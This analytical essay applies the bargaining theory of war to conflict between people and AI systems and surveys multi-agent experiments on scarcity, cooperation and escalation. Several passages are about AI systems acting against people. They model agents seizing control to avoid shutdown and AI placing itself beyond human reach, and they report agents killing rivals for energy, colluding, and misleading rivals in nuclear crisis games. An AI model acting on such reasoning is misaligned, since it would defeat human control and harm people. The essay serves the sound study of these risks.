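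Recovery from a hostile AI system depends partly on speed. People can recover if they notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out before the AI puts itself beyond their reach. If they need 12 hours, they will stop a system that needs a day to establish itself, but not one that needs six hours. As AI gets faster, failures could therefore become irreversible without becoming more common. Better AI might also help defenders respond faster, so it isn't obvious which side would gain.

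So far, only arguments support the claim that failures will become irreversible. The 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed are experiments, and the press reports of OpenAI's incidents describe agents that did more than they should have, but none that people were unable to stop. This is only mildly reassuring, because those systems may not have been capable enough to cause anything worse.

Drills would provide better evidence. A company could release a test agent into a sealed replica of its network, time how long staff took to find and stop every copy of the agent, and repeat this with each new model. To test for passive loss of control, a bank or hospital could switch off its AI for a day each year and record what stopped working and how long recovery took. If recovery took longer each year, the institution would be losing control even though its AI had never disobeyed an order.

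## When competition for resources leads to conflict

People and uncontrolled AI systems may want the same land, electricity and chips. Their interests would then conflict, but that alone doesn't give them a reason to fight. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist Fearon described the central puzzle about war as why wars happen even though they are costly. Fighting destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on roughly the division they expect a war to produce and share what the war would have destroyed.

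### Why scarcity alone does not start a war

The standard model has two sides, A and B, and a resource of size 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the war destroys a share d of the resource, and the winner takes the rest. On average A gets p(1 − d) from fighting and B gets (1 − p)(1 − d). A will therefore accept any share of at least p(1 − d), and B will let A have anything that leaves B its own minimum:

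p(1 − d) ≤ A's share ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

This is the bargaining range. Its width is exactly d, the share that a war would destroy. If the sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and war would destroy a fifth of the resource (d = 0.2), each expects 0.4 from fighting, and any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI. (His paper prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's minimum, not A's maximum.)

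The range doesn't depend on how much there is to divide. If half the land disappears, each side's expected gain from war also halves, and both sides still prefer the same percentage splits to fighting. Unequal strength doesn't remove the range either. If A has an 80% chance of winning, the range shifts up to 0.64–0.84. Scarcity and strength affect how much each side gets, but they don't explain why the sides fail to agree.

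Baliga and Sjöström (2024) draw the same conclusion in *Causes of War*, a survey of economic models. They add that sides can often compromise by bringing in other goods. In 238 BC, Carthage avoided a war with Rome by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents, a large sum.

In the model, both sides agree on the odds, trust each other to keep a deal and don't enjoy hurting each other. War becomes possible when one of these conditions fails.

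### When the sides disagree about who would win

Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at a, while B puts A's chance at b. A demands at least a(1 − d), and B will concede at most 1 − (1 − b)(1 − d). No deal satisfies both if:

a − b > d / (1 − d)

If war would destroy a fifth of the resource, the two sides can agree on a split as long as A's estimate of its own chance of winning is no more than 0.25 above B's estimate of A's chance. If A's estimate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, A will demand at least 0.48 of the resource and B will concede up to 0.52, so they can agree. If A's estimate is 0.7 instead, A will demand at least 0.56 and they can't. Differing estimates prevent agreement only when the sides are too optimistic, and two sides that both expect to lose will find it easier to agree.

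The sides could try to reach a settlement by sharing what they know about their strength, but each has a reason to bluff. Suppose only B knows whether it is strong, with an 80% chance of beating A, or weak, with a 30% chance. A considers the two equally likely, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the resources in a war. A strong B won't accept less than 0.7. A would keep 0.3 if it gave that much to B regardless of B's strength, but it would get 0.35 on average by fighting. A could offer less to an opponent that admitted to being weak, but then a weak B would claim to be strong, unless the claim carried some risk of war.

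Baliga and Sjöström prove that when uncertainty about strength is large enough compared with the cost of war, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace. Uncertainty about how much the other side minds fighting is less dangerous, because if both sides agree on the odds of winning, each would rather divide the resources in proportion to strength than fight, however it feels about the costs.

### When one side is growing stronger

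A deal can also fail when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose A and B divide a resource of size 1 in each of two rounds. B has a 20% chance of winning a war now, but its chance will rise to 90% before the second round. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Whoever wins a war in the first round controls the resource in both rounds.
- War destroys a fifth of the resource in the round when it happens and does no later damage.
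- Both sides value the two rounds equally.
- Neither side can make a binding promise about the second round or borrow against it.

If A fights now, it has an 80% chance of winning 0.8 in the first round and 1 in the second, for an expected value of 1.44. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole resource, worth 1, in the first round. In the second round, B could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting, so B will demand at least that much and leave A at most 0.28. A therefore fights now, because peace would give it at most 1.28.

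If B's chance of winning will rise only to 50%, B can demand just 0.4 in the second round. Peace is then worth up to 1.6 to A, so the two can make a deal. They can no longer make one if B's chance will rise above 70%.

When A fights, both sides end up with less than they could have had. B expects only 0.36 from a war now, so a deal that gave A 1.5 units over the two rounds and B 0.5 would be better for both than war. But in the second round B could get 0.72 by fighting, and nobody could make it keep to the deal. This is a commitment problem, and a war that a declining side starts because of it is a preventive war.

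This result depends on the assumptions. If the war also destroyed a fifth of the resource in the second round, fighting would be worth 1.28 to A, the same as the best possible peace. A longer future makes war more likely. Suppose the resource yields 1 unit every year forever, each side values next year's income at 90% of this year's, and each side loses 0.1 once if they fight. Owning the resource is then worth 10. If B's chance of winning will rise from 20% to 50% next year, fighting now is worth 7.9 to A, while peace is worth at most 5.59. The same rise did not lead to war over two rounds, but it does here because B's concessions this year can't make up for everything A will lose later.

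The speed of the shift in power also matters. If B's chance rose only to 21% next year, peace could be worth as much as 8.2 to A, and A would have no reason to attack. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational sides may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent one.

Sometimes a deal to avoid war shifts power between the two sides. Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to stay away, only for them to come back for more. In their example, each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the resource if they fight, and B's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the resource. If B starts with a share of 0.1, its chance of winning is 54%, and A would rather concede up to 0.64 than fight. But with 0.64 of the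 resource, B would have about a 76% chance of winning and would attack for the rest. B will stay peaceful only if it gets at least two thirds, which is more than A will give, so they fight. A dispute with AI systems over chips and power stations could go the same way, since a settlement that gave them more computing power would also make them stronger.

### Attacking first, and getting stuck

Fear of an immediate attack can start a war even if nobody expects power to shift later. Suppose two evenly matched sides would destroy a fifth of a resource by fighting over it. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, each can expect to gain 56% of the resource, on average, from a surprise attack. No division gives both sides that much, so either may attack before the other does. If striking first raises the chance only to 60%, the expected gain is 48%, and neither side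 has reason to attack if they can split the resource equally.

Baliga and Sjöström show that fear of attack can spread from a few aggressive players to everyone else. A side that strongly prefers peace may attack because the other side might be aggressive, and the other side may attack because it knows this. In some versions of their model, war is certain even when truly aggressive players are very rare.

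War can also result from bargaining tactics. A country might send soldiers into disputed territory so that it can't withdraw without humiliation, forcing the other side to back down or fight. If both sides try this and each attempt has a 50% chance of becoming irreversible, there is a 25% chance that both get stuck and go to war. In the 1750s, Britain and France built forts in the Ohio River Valley to strengthen their claims. Their troops clashed, neither government could easily retreat, and they ended up in a war that neither had wanted, according to one historian the survey cites.

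More destructive weapons may not prevent such wars. In the basic model, making war more destructive widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. But it also makes a side that hasn't committed itself willing to concede more, which increases the reward for committing first. In Baliga and Sjöström's version of the model, making war more destructive makes it more likely.

### A fuller list of causes

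In the series of posts *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask whether very capable AI systems would still get into such wars. The second post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, lists every way they could find for rational agents to end up with an outcome that all the agents like less than some alternative. The last column of the table gives possible remedies.

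| Cause | What goes wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A side can't or won't reveal how strong it is or how willing it is to fight | Inspection |
| No way to commit | The sides can't trust each other to keep a deal | A joint successor that carries out the deal |
| Indivisible prize | The sides can't divide the prize or draw lots for it | A lottery that binds the loser |
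| Settling on a bad outcome | Each side fights because it rightly expects the other to fight | A joint switch to peace |
| Incompatible commitments | The sides bind themselves to demands that can't both be met | Commitments with a fallback |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | A side refuses to cooperate because the other might punish cooperators | Evidence of how the other side makes decisions |

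Clifton and colleagues consider the fourth cause unlikely and the sixth implausible. They also distinguish all six from cases in which an agent has no wish to avoid conflict. An unforgiving agent might prefer to punish its opponent forever if it can't have the settlement it wants. A purely spiteful agent wants whatever is worst for the other side.

Milder spite still narrows the bargaining range. If each side gains s units of satisfaction from every unit that the other loses, the width of the range falls from d to:

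d × (1 − s) / (1 + s)

In the evenly matched example, the range without spite runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If s is 0.5, it shrinks to between about 0.47 and 0.53. If s is 1, so that each side cares as much about hurting the other as about helping itself, only an equal split is acceptable to both, and even a slight disagreement about the odds leads to war. Risk-seeking has a similar effect. If each side valued a share at its square, each would demand at least 0.57, and no deal would be possible.

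AI systems might acquire such preferences in training. If developers keep the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by hurting an opponent more than it hurts itself. Evolution may have favoured such preferences too. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) models small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries. The preferences that survive evolution in the model lead players to reject some peaceful divisions they would accept if they cared only about their own gains. Developers might avoid this in AI systems by selecting agents by how well the whole group does, but that could also teach the agents to collude.

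### What AI systems could fix by inspecting one another

AI systems may be able to address the first two causes in ways that people can't. An AI system could let a rival examine a copy of it, including its goals and any commitments it has made. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, each side could send a copy of itself to a closed meeting. The copies would inspect each other and report back only what the sides needed to reach a deal.

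The two systems could make the deal binding by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry it out. In the two-round example, the successor would give B its 0.5 and ignore any later demand for 0.72. Dai's proposal for merging AI systems works much the same way. A lottery could settle who gets an indivisible prize, since the successor would enforce the result.

Neither method fully solves the problem of incompatible commitments, because each side may have to bind itself before it knows what the other has done. Two honest systems could show each other their commitments and discover that they were already bound to fight. Clifton and colleagues suggest commitments with a fallback, such as "if our demands clash, we go to a second round of bargaining". They also describe surrogate goals, which make an AI system respond to threats of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as if they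 were threats to what its overseers value, so that nobody would lose much if an opponent carried them out.

The methods may also come too late, because AI systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can build a trustworthy successor or understand another system's inner workings. Even if they could do these things, a system that spent months making itself easier to inspect might fall behind a rival that spent the time becoming more powerful. In the far future, the wartime behaviour of a whole civilisation of AI systems might be too complicated for anyone to verify.

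Partial progress could even make things worse. An AI system that can make its threats more believable may threaten more often, and some of those threats will fail, so the system will have to carry them out. We probably shouldn't assume, then, that systems will be more peaceful at every stage as they become more intelligent.

People are at a particular disadvantage in proving that they will keep a deal. A government can't send a copy of its cabinet to be examined, and it can't rebuild itself to stop later governments from breaking its promises. Two AI systems might therefore be able to make peace with each other when neither could make a reliable deal with people.

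### When many rivals can coexist without a ruler

If there are many contenders and nobody to enforce agreements, they could settle into a lasting balance in which each puts some of its resources into weapons. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) calls this anarchy, by which he means an order, rather than chaos, that arises when all participants can seize and defend resources and each divides its effort between production and fighting. He finds that this order can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

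The first condition concerns how decisive force is. If two sides put F₁ and F₂ into fighting, a common formula for the first side's chance of winning, or its share of the resource, is:

F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

The decisiveness, m, measures how much an advantage in force improves a side's chance of winning. A side with twice its rival's force has a 59% chance of winning if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 80% if m is 2. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) mentions earlier work that calls m a "technology parameter". Its value is high in conventional war and low in guerrilla war, where a small force that can hide and scatter is hard to destroy.

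Decisiveness matters so much because the resources a side holds after one round determine how much it can put into the next. Suppose one side starts with 60% of a resource and the other with 40%. Both always put the same proportion of what they hold into fighting, and they divide the resource again after each round according to the formula. The table shows the first side's share.

| Decisiveness (m) | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
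|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

When force isn't very decisive, the weaker side catches up, but when it is, a modest lead soon becomes near-total control. AI could make force more or less decisive. One software flaw might let an attacker take over thousands of machines at once, but it also takes little effort to hide copies of a program in many places, which could make the weaker side hard to eliminate.

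Scarcity does matter for the second condition. Suppose ten contenders share 100 units equally, spend 30% on fighting and need 5 units each to survive. Each has 7 units left after fighting, so the balance can continue. If the resource shrinks to 60 units, each has only 4.2 left, which is too little to survive, and a contender that will die anyway has little to lose by gambling on a war. People may reach this point before AI systems do, because a person needs food and water every day, while an AI system could stay on a disk through a decade of scarcity and restart when power was cheap.

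When either condition fails, Hirshleifer expects anarchy to give way to formless disorder, which he calls "amorphy", or to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy. A hierarchy under one dominant AI system would be a singleton.

In Hirshleifer's model, which treats each contender as a single actor, anarchy collapses abruptly once decisiveness passes a point somewhere above 1. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, models contenders as groups whose members would each prefer to leave the fighting to the others. He finds that anarchy can then be stable even when force is highly decisive, although it becomes easier to upset. Human armies have this free-rider problem, but copies of one AI model with a shared goal might not, so their rivalries could be less stable than ours.

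The outcome also depends on whether the model compares the two forces by ratio or by difference. With the ratio formula, an unarmed side always loses to an opponent with a single soldier, so nobody can safely disarm. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, studies the difference version, in which an unarmed side still has some chance. Conflict in this version can end in peace, submission, insurgency or war, depending on the circumstances. These models help show what a balance depends on, but their results are very sensitive to m, which nobody has measured for a contest between AI systems.

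### Reasons to expect war between people and AI

Goldstein argues that people and AI are more likely to go to war than two human states with similar disagreements. He considers AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with ours and are about as powerful as humanity, since bargaining models are most useful at that level of power. Most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems inside human states could fight as a loosely organised insurgency without a government of their own.

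His first reason is that the two sides would probably disagree about the odds. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war. Nobody has fought an AI–human war, much of it might take place on computer networks, and biological weapons wouldn't harm software. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People may be badly overconfident if they are used to thinking of AI as a tool. If people put AI's chance of winning at zero, AI systems put it at 30%, and war would destroy a fifth of the resource, the AI systems would demand at least 24% of it and people would offer at most 20%.

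There is some reason for more optimism about avoiding conflict with AI systems. Developers can test an AI system, copy it and study its internals, which no government can do with a foreign army. Models that learn from human writing may also reason about war much as people do. But these advantages would shrink if the systems escaped or learned to hide their abilities.

The second reason is the shift in power toward AI. AI systems tend to improve as companies spend more on computing and data, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help to design their own successors. People might therefore want to attack while they still can, and AI systems might strike first because they expect an attack. The two most natural subjects for a deal, letting AI improve itself and giving people a working off switch, would make this worse because each would strengthen one side. Goldstein compares them to the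 Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that gave a decisive advantage to whoever held it.

This argument depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If AI improves steadily and both sides can see it, they may be able to adjust the terms gradually. If a system could double its abilities in a week, they would have no time to do so.

Goldstein's third reason is about how bad a war would get once it started. Human enemies often limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as rivers, national borders and the ban on nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. Each side can recognise them without a formal agreement, and each has something similar to lose if the other crosses them. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side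 therefore does better by holding back only if the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

People could find it hard to be that confident about AI. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so they couldn't promise to spare ours in return for our sparing theirs. Their data centres may also be in human cities, where people couldn't bomb them without killing their own citizens.

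*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion by a different argument. In one example, an agent earns a reward of r in each period while it runs, and the agent values each period's reward at 99% of the one before. People have a 1% chance of shutting it down in each period. Obeying is worth about 50r to the agent. Seizing control is worth 99r minus a one-time loss, so the agent does better by seizing control if that loss is less than about 49r. People who understand this will want to shut the agent down first. Saklakov proves that peace isn't stable in his model unless confronting people would leave the agent worse off.

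He assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If a failed attempt ended in shutdown, the agent would need at least a 51% chance of success even if trying had no other downside. The agent in his model can also only obey or seize control, which leaves out the possibility of a deal, the subject of the bargaining model.

### Why destructive conflict is still unproven

In *Defending Alignment*, a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, Svarc thinks that writers on AI risk move too quickly from conflicting goals to destruction. Goldstein and his co-authors had argued in the earlier paper that AI systems would come into conflict with people. Svarc points out that nation states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict with one another, but that alone is not a good reason to think they will destroy humanity. Someone who predicts destruction should explain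 how it would happen, for example by describing the weapons involved and who controls them.

Like Thorstad, Svarc argues that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it at any cost. To expect catastrophe, we would have to believe that for a wide range of goals, an AI system's best option is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity. He finds no argument for this in the paper.

The objection has less force against *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, because Goldstein explains how opposed interests could turn into a war. But he assumes AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly human-level power, and he gives no probability that they will exist. His three causes also show only that a deal might fail, and states have gone through many shifts in power and disputes about military strength without fighting. The case for taking AI–human war seriously seems good, but the case for treating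 it as the default is much weaker.

### Whether rights for AI could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AI systems legal rights starts from a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AI leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although peace would give each of them three times as much.

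Humans and AI systems can't rely on promises not to attack each other, because each side would gain by breaking them. If AI systems had legal rights, they could work for people and keep the money they earned, and people would benefit from the work. Trade also proceeds in small steps, so each side can see whether the other honours one contract before signing the next.

Suppose trade doubles the value of peace to 6,000 for each side and leaves the other figures unchanged. Attacking a peaceful partner would then bring in less than continuing to trade, and peace would be the better choice for either side as long as it thought the other was more than 50% likely to be peaceful. Without rights, attacking is always better; with them, peace would be better if the sides trusted each other. They would still have to build that trust, and a smaller gain from trade might not be enough. If peace were worth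 only 4,500, attacking would still be better whatever the other side did.

Rights might also reduce an AI's fear of being switched off. In Saklakov's example, cutting the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period raises the value of obeying from about 50r to 91r. The agent would then seize control only if it lost less than about 8r by doing so. But people would give up some control in exchange, and would regret it if the system turned out to be dangerous.

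A growing imbalance of power is harder to fix with rights. AI systems that own what they earn can buy more computing and become stronger, as B does in Ethelred's trap. Goldstein notes that a rising power that profits from trade has less reason to demand new terms. That may help for a while, but the courts that enforce AI systems' contracts could protect people only as long as the AI systems obeyed the courts. People might also break the bargain, since a new government could repeal the rights. The proposal is most promising while each side can still hurt the other badly.

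Goldstein suggests several other ways to prevent a war:

- Researchers could develop better measures of AI's military abilities and run war games, so that the two sides would be more likely to agree on the odds.
- Governments could limit how fast AI improves, which would slow the shift in power.
- People could give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, to create a clear border.
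- Each side could publish a list of what it would destroy in return for each attack, for example a particular data centre for a particular city.
- Democracies could include AI systems in their politics, since democracies rarely fight one another.

Some of his proposals conflict. He also suggests building AI systems with very different designs and attaching them to different countries so that they would find it hard to unite, but giving them a shared territory and government would make uniting easier. A state in Antarctica might make a war easier to limit, but it would also give AI systems a base from which to fight one. Limits on the speed of improvement look safer because they would slow the shift in power without creating an organised opponent. They would work best if people imposed them before there were AI systems to bargain with.

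### What a peaceful deal could leave for people

Avoiding war doesn't guarantee people a good outcome. Suppose AI systems would have a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the resource. They could expect to get 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, of the resource by fighting, so they wouldn't accept less in a peaceful deal. People could expect to get 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.99%, by fighting. Any peaceful deal would therefore leave people with between 0.99% and 1.99% of the resource.

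Whether people could live on a 1% share depends on what the sides are dividing. If AI had made the economy 100 times larger, 1% of it would be as much as people have today. If the sides were dividing the Earth's farmland, getting only 1% would be a disaster for people.

The deal would also be fragile. If war destroys only 1% of the resource, the two sides can't agree when AI's estimate of its chance of winning is more than about one percentage point higher than people's estimate of it. If war destroyed a fifth, they could still agree with a gap of up to 25 points. As AI becomes stronger and loses less by fighting, people's share shrinks, and so does the amount of disagreement a deal can survive. People could get a better deal by making war more damaging to AI, for example by keeping control of power stations and chip factories that it couldn't quickly replace. If war would destroy 30% of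 the resource, a deal could leave people as much as 30.7%, even with the same 1% chance of winning. But the minimum they would have to accept would fall slightly, to 0.7%, and their share between those limits would depend on how well they bargained.

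## How AI agents have behaved when resources are scarce

In the bargaining model, scarcity alone gives nobody a reason to fight. Researchers can test this on AI agents by varying only how much there is to share.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test at DeepMind in which two agents collected apples in a simple video game called Gathering. Each apple earned a point and grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed its rival from the game for a while. Firing earned no points, so an agent's only reason to fire was to have the apples to itself.

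The agents learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They fired at their rival more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. Scarcity made them more aggressive, but only under rules that prevented a settlement, because the agents couldn't talk, divide up the apples or promise anything.

Those agents were tiny neural networks trained only on the game. Language models are trained on human writing, so ideas about fairness, survival or war in that writing may affect how they play. This makes it harder to tell whether their behavior comes from scarcity, the prompt, the training or the rules.

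### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI gets better at communicating, but think greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse.

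Researchers demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5 that had to let an emergency vehicle through. They had trained one copy to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Training the copies on conflicting rules caused these failures, and a shared rule would prevent them.

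This definition of conflict includes more than fighting. If several fishing crews empty a lake that could have fed them all for years, that counts as conflict even if nobody attacks anyone.

### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of this kind of problem. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses.

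If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers fully and each gets 120 tons over a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, nothing is left, so each gets only 20. But a single agent can gain by taking more while the others hold back.

The researchers tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, with its groups lasting the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus groups lasted the year in 7 runs and GPT-4 groups in only 1. Small models such as Llama-3-8B used up the resource in the first month in every run.

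Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to agents not working out the long-term effects of their choices. Groups lasted significantly longer when the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Discussion also reduced overuse by 21%. Much of this looks more like miscoordination than a clash of interests. Conflict was clearer when the researchers added a newcomer prompted to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. All three resources grew back at the same rate, so the results don't show how much scarcity contributed.

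*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) varies the scarcity and lets five agents govern their own fishery. The agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can punish overfishing, move fish between agents or expel a member. In the harshest condition, fishing isn't enough by itself to keep all five alive. The agents readily drafted laws to expel members but almost never passed them, even when doing so would have saved the group. This reluctance probably came from training, and it may not be very robust, because the researchers could steer how willing agents were to sacrifice others or themselves.

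### When only the scarcity changes

The cleanest test of scarcity is an energy experiment. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of a model run households that both produce and use electricity. After using their own supply, the households together needed 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve. The reserve, S, regrew each day by:

r × S × (1 − S/K)

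The researchers changed only r, the regrowth rate. K is the reserve's capacity, initially 60 kWh. The reserve regrows fastest when half full, and the table shows how far below that level it was on average.

| Peak regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

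In the last condition, agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. It would have held steady if each household had saved about 0.46 kWh a night, less than 5% of its total demand. In the first half of the runs, the GPT agents asked for only 4% more than peak regrowth, yet the reserve ran out every time. The reserve regrows more slowly once it falls below half full, so even a small excess does more and more damage.

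Scarcity changed the agents' behavior, since the prompt and the other rules stayed the same. But they probably affected it too. The prompt included an instruction for each agent to keep its own power on and a warning that heavy use could hurt the whole group. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

Selfishness doesn't fully explain the result either. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would drain it at 90%. The models behaved more like the less patient households, perhaps because they planned badly.

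### Killing for energy

Unlike agents in the lake and energy experiments, those in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) could attack each other. In a grid world, they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. An agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt explained these rules but didn't tell agents to survive.

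In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. Staying still used one unit per step and moving used two, so both would soon die. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

These percentages are consistent with six trials per model, so 83% means five out of six. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o attacked in only one trial out of six. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

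Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression without the sentence reflected a real survival instinct. But the model may instead have been continuing whatever kind of story the prompt suggested, and the prompt included the option to "attack and kill other agents". They also didn't run the two-agent test with plenty of energy, so it can't show that scarcity caused the attacks. In a larger world with food, GPT-4o agents often shared and still occasionally attacked.

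The paper concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test. The results are stronger evidence of differences between models than of a trend with size.

### Leaders in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested escalation by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

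Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It never won without a deadline, but won 75% of games with one. In one game, it was restrained for 18 turns, so Gemini expected a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead launched a large nuclear campaign, which became all-out nuclear war because the game sometimes made actions more extreme by accident. GPT-5.2's other all-out war was also the result of such an accident, while Gemini chose one deliberately.

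Gemini's mistake is an example of the information problem in the theory of war, because it lacked information about what its rival was willing to do. The leaders also had a commitment problem, because their announcements weren't binding. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, which may have made concessions look pointless. Some scenarios were about resources, but Payne didn't vary scarcity separately. The scenarios also differed between games with and without deadlines, which may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. The games are good evidence that models can escalate and mislead rivals when the rules reward it, but weaker evidence of what they would do with real weapons.

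### What binding agreements change

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agreements more directly. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games where each player gains by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. They then changed the rules in ways that should make cooperation worthwhile. In the table, 0% is what players get if everyone is selfish, and 100% if everyone cooperates.

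| Change to the game | How it works | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 7% |
| Full reputation | Players change partners and see a partner's record and those of its past partners | 23% |
| Simple reputation | Players change partners and see only a partner's own record | 32% |
| Repetition | Players keep the same partner for an unknown number of rounds | 59% |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
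| Contracts | Players can agree on enforceable payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

The researchers proved that mediation, contracts, repetition and full reputation can all support cooperation among perfectly rational players, so the large differences came from how the models handled these mechanisms.

Contracts work by changing which choice earns more points. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so defecting always earns one point more. If both players sign a contract that requires a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

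But contracts didn't benefit all the models equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff, while GPT-4o got 45%. Agents can avoid a destructive outcome and still leave a weaker party with much less.

Competition between models also had opposite effects depending on the rules. In a simulation where successful models gradually replaced the others, results rose to about 99% or more with contracts, mediation or repetition, but fell to 2% without any of them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a larger population without contracts or communication. Three small models wrote selfish and public-spirited strategies as computer programs, and 512 simulated users copied the strategies that earned others more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and almost everyone did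 badly.

In one of the games, selfishness becomes more tempting as the group grows because of how the gains are shared. Each unit an agent contributes is doubled and split equally among the group, so the contributor gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Even in the larger group, everyone would gain if all contributed.

Rules that help agents cooperate could also help them collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents colluded or divided markets among themselves without explicit instructions. Such collusion would hurt their customers, and its motive is profit, not scarcity. The lake, energy and contract experiments included no outsiders whom the agents' cooperation could harm, so they can't show whether cooperation among AI agents would be good for people.

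### Whether stronger models cooperate more

Leibo and colleagues found that the effect of capability depended on the game. Larger networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, a second game where two wolves earned more by catching their prey together. The larger networks were better at learning the harder behavior in each game, which was aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

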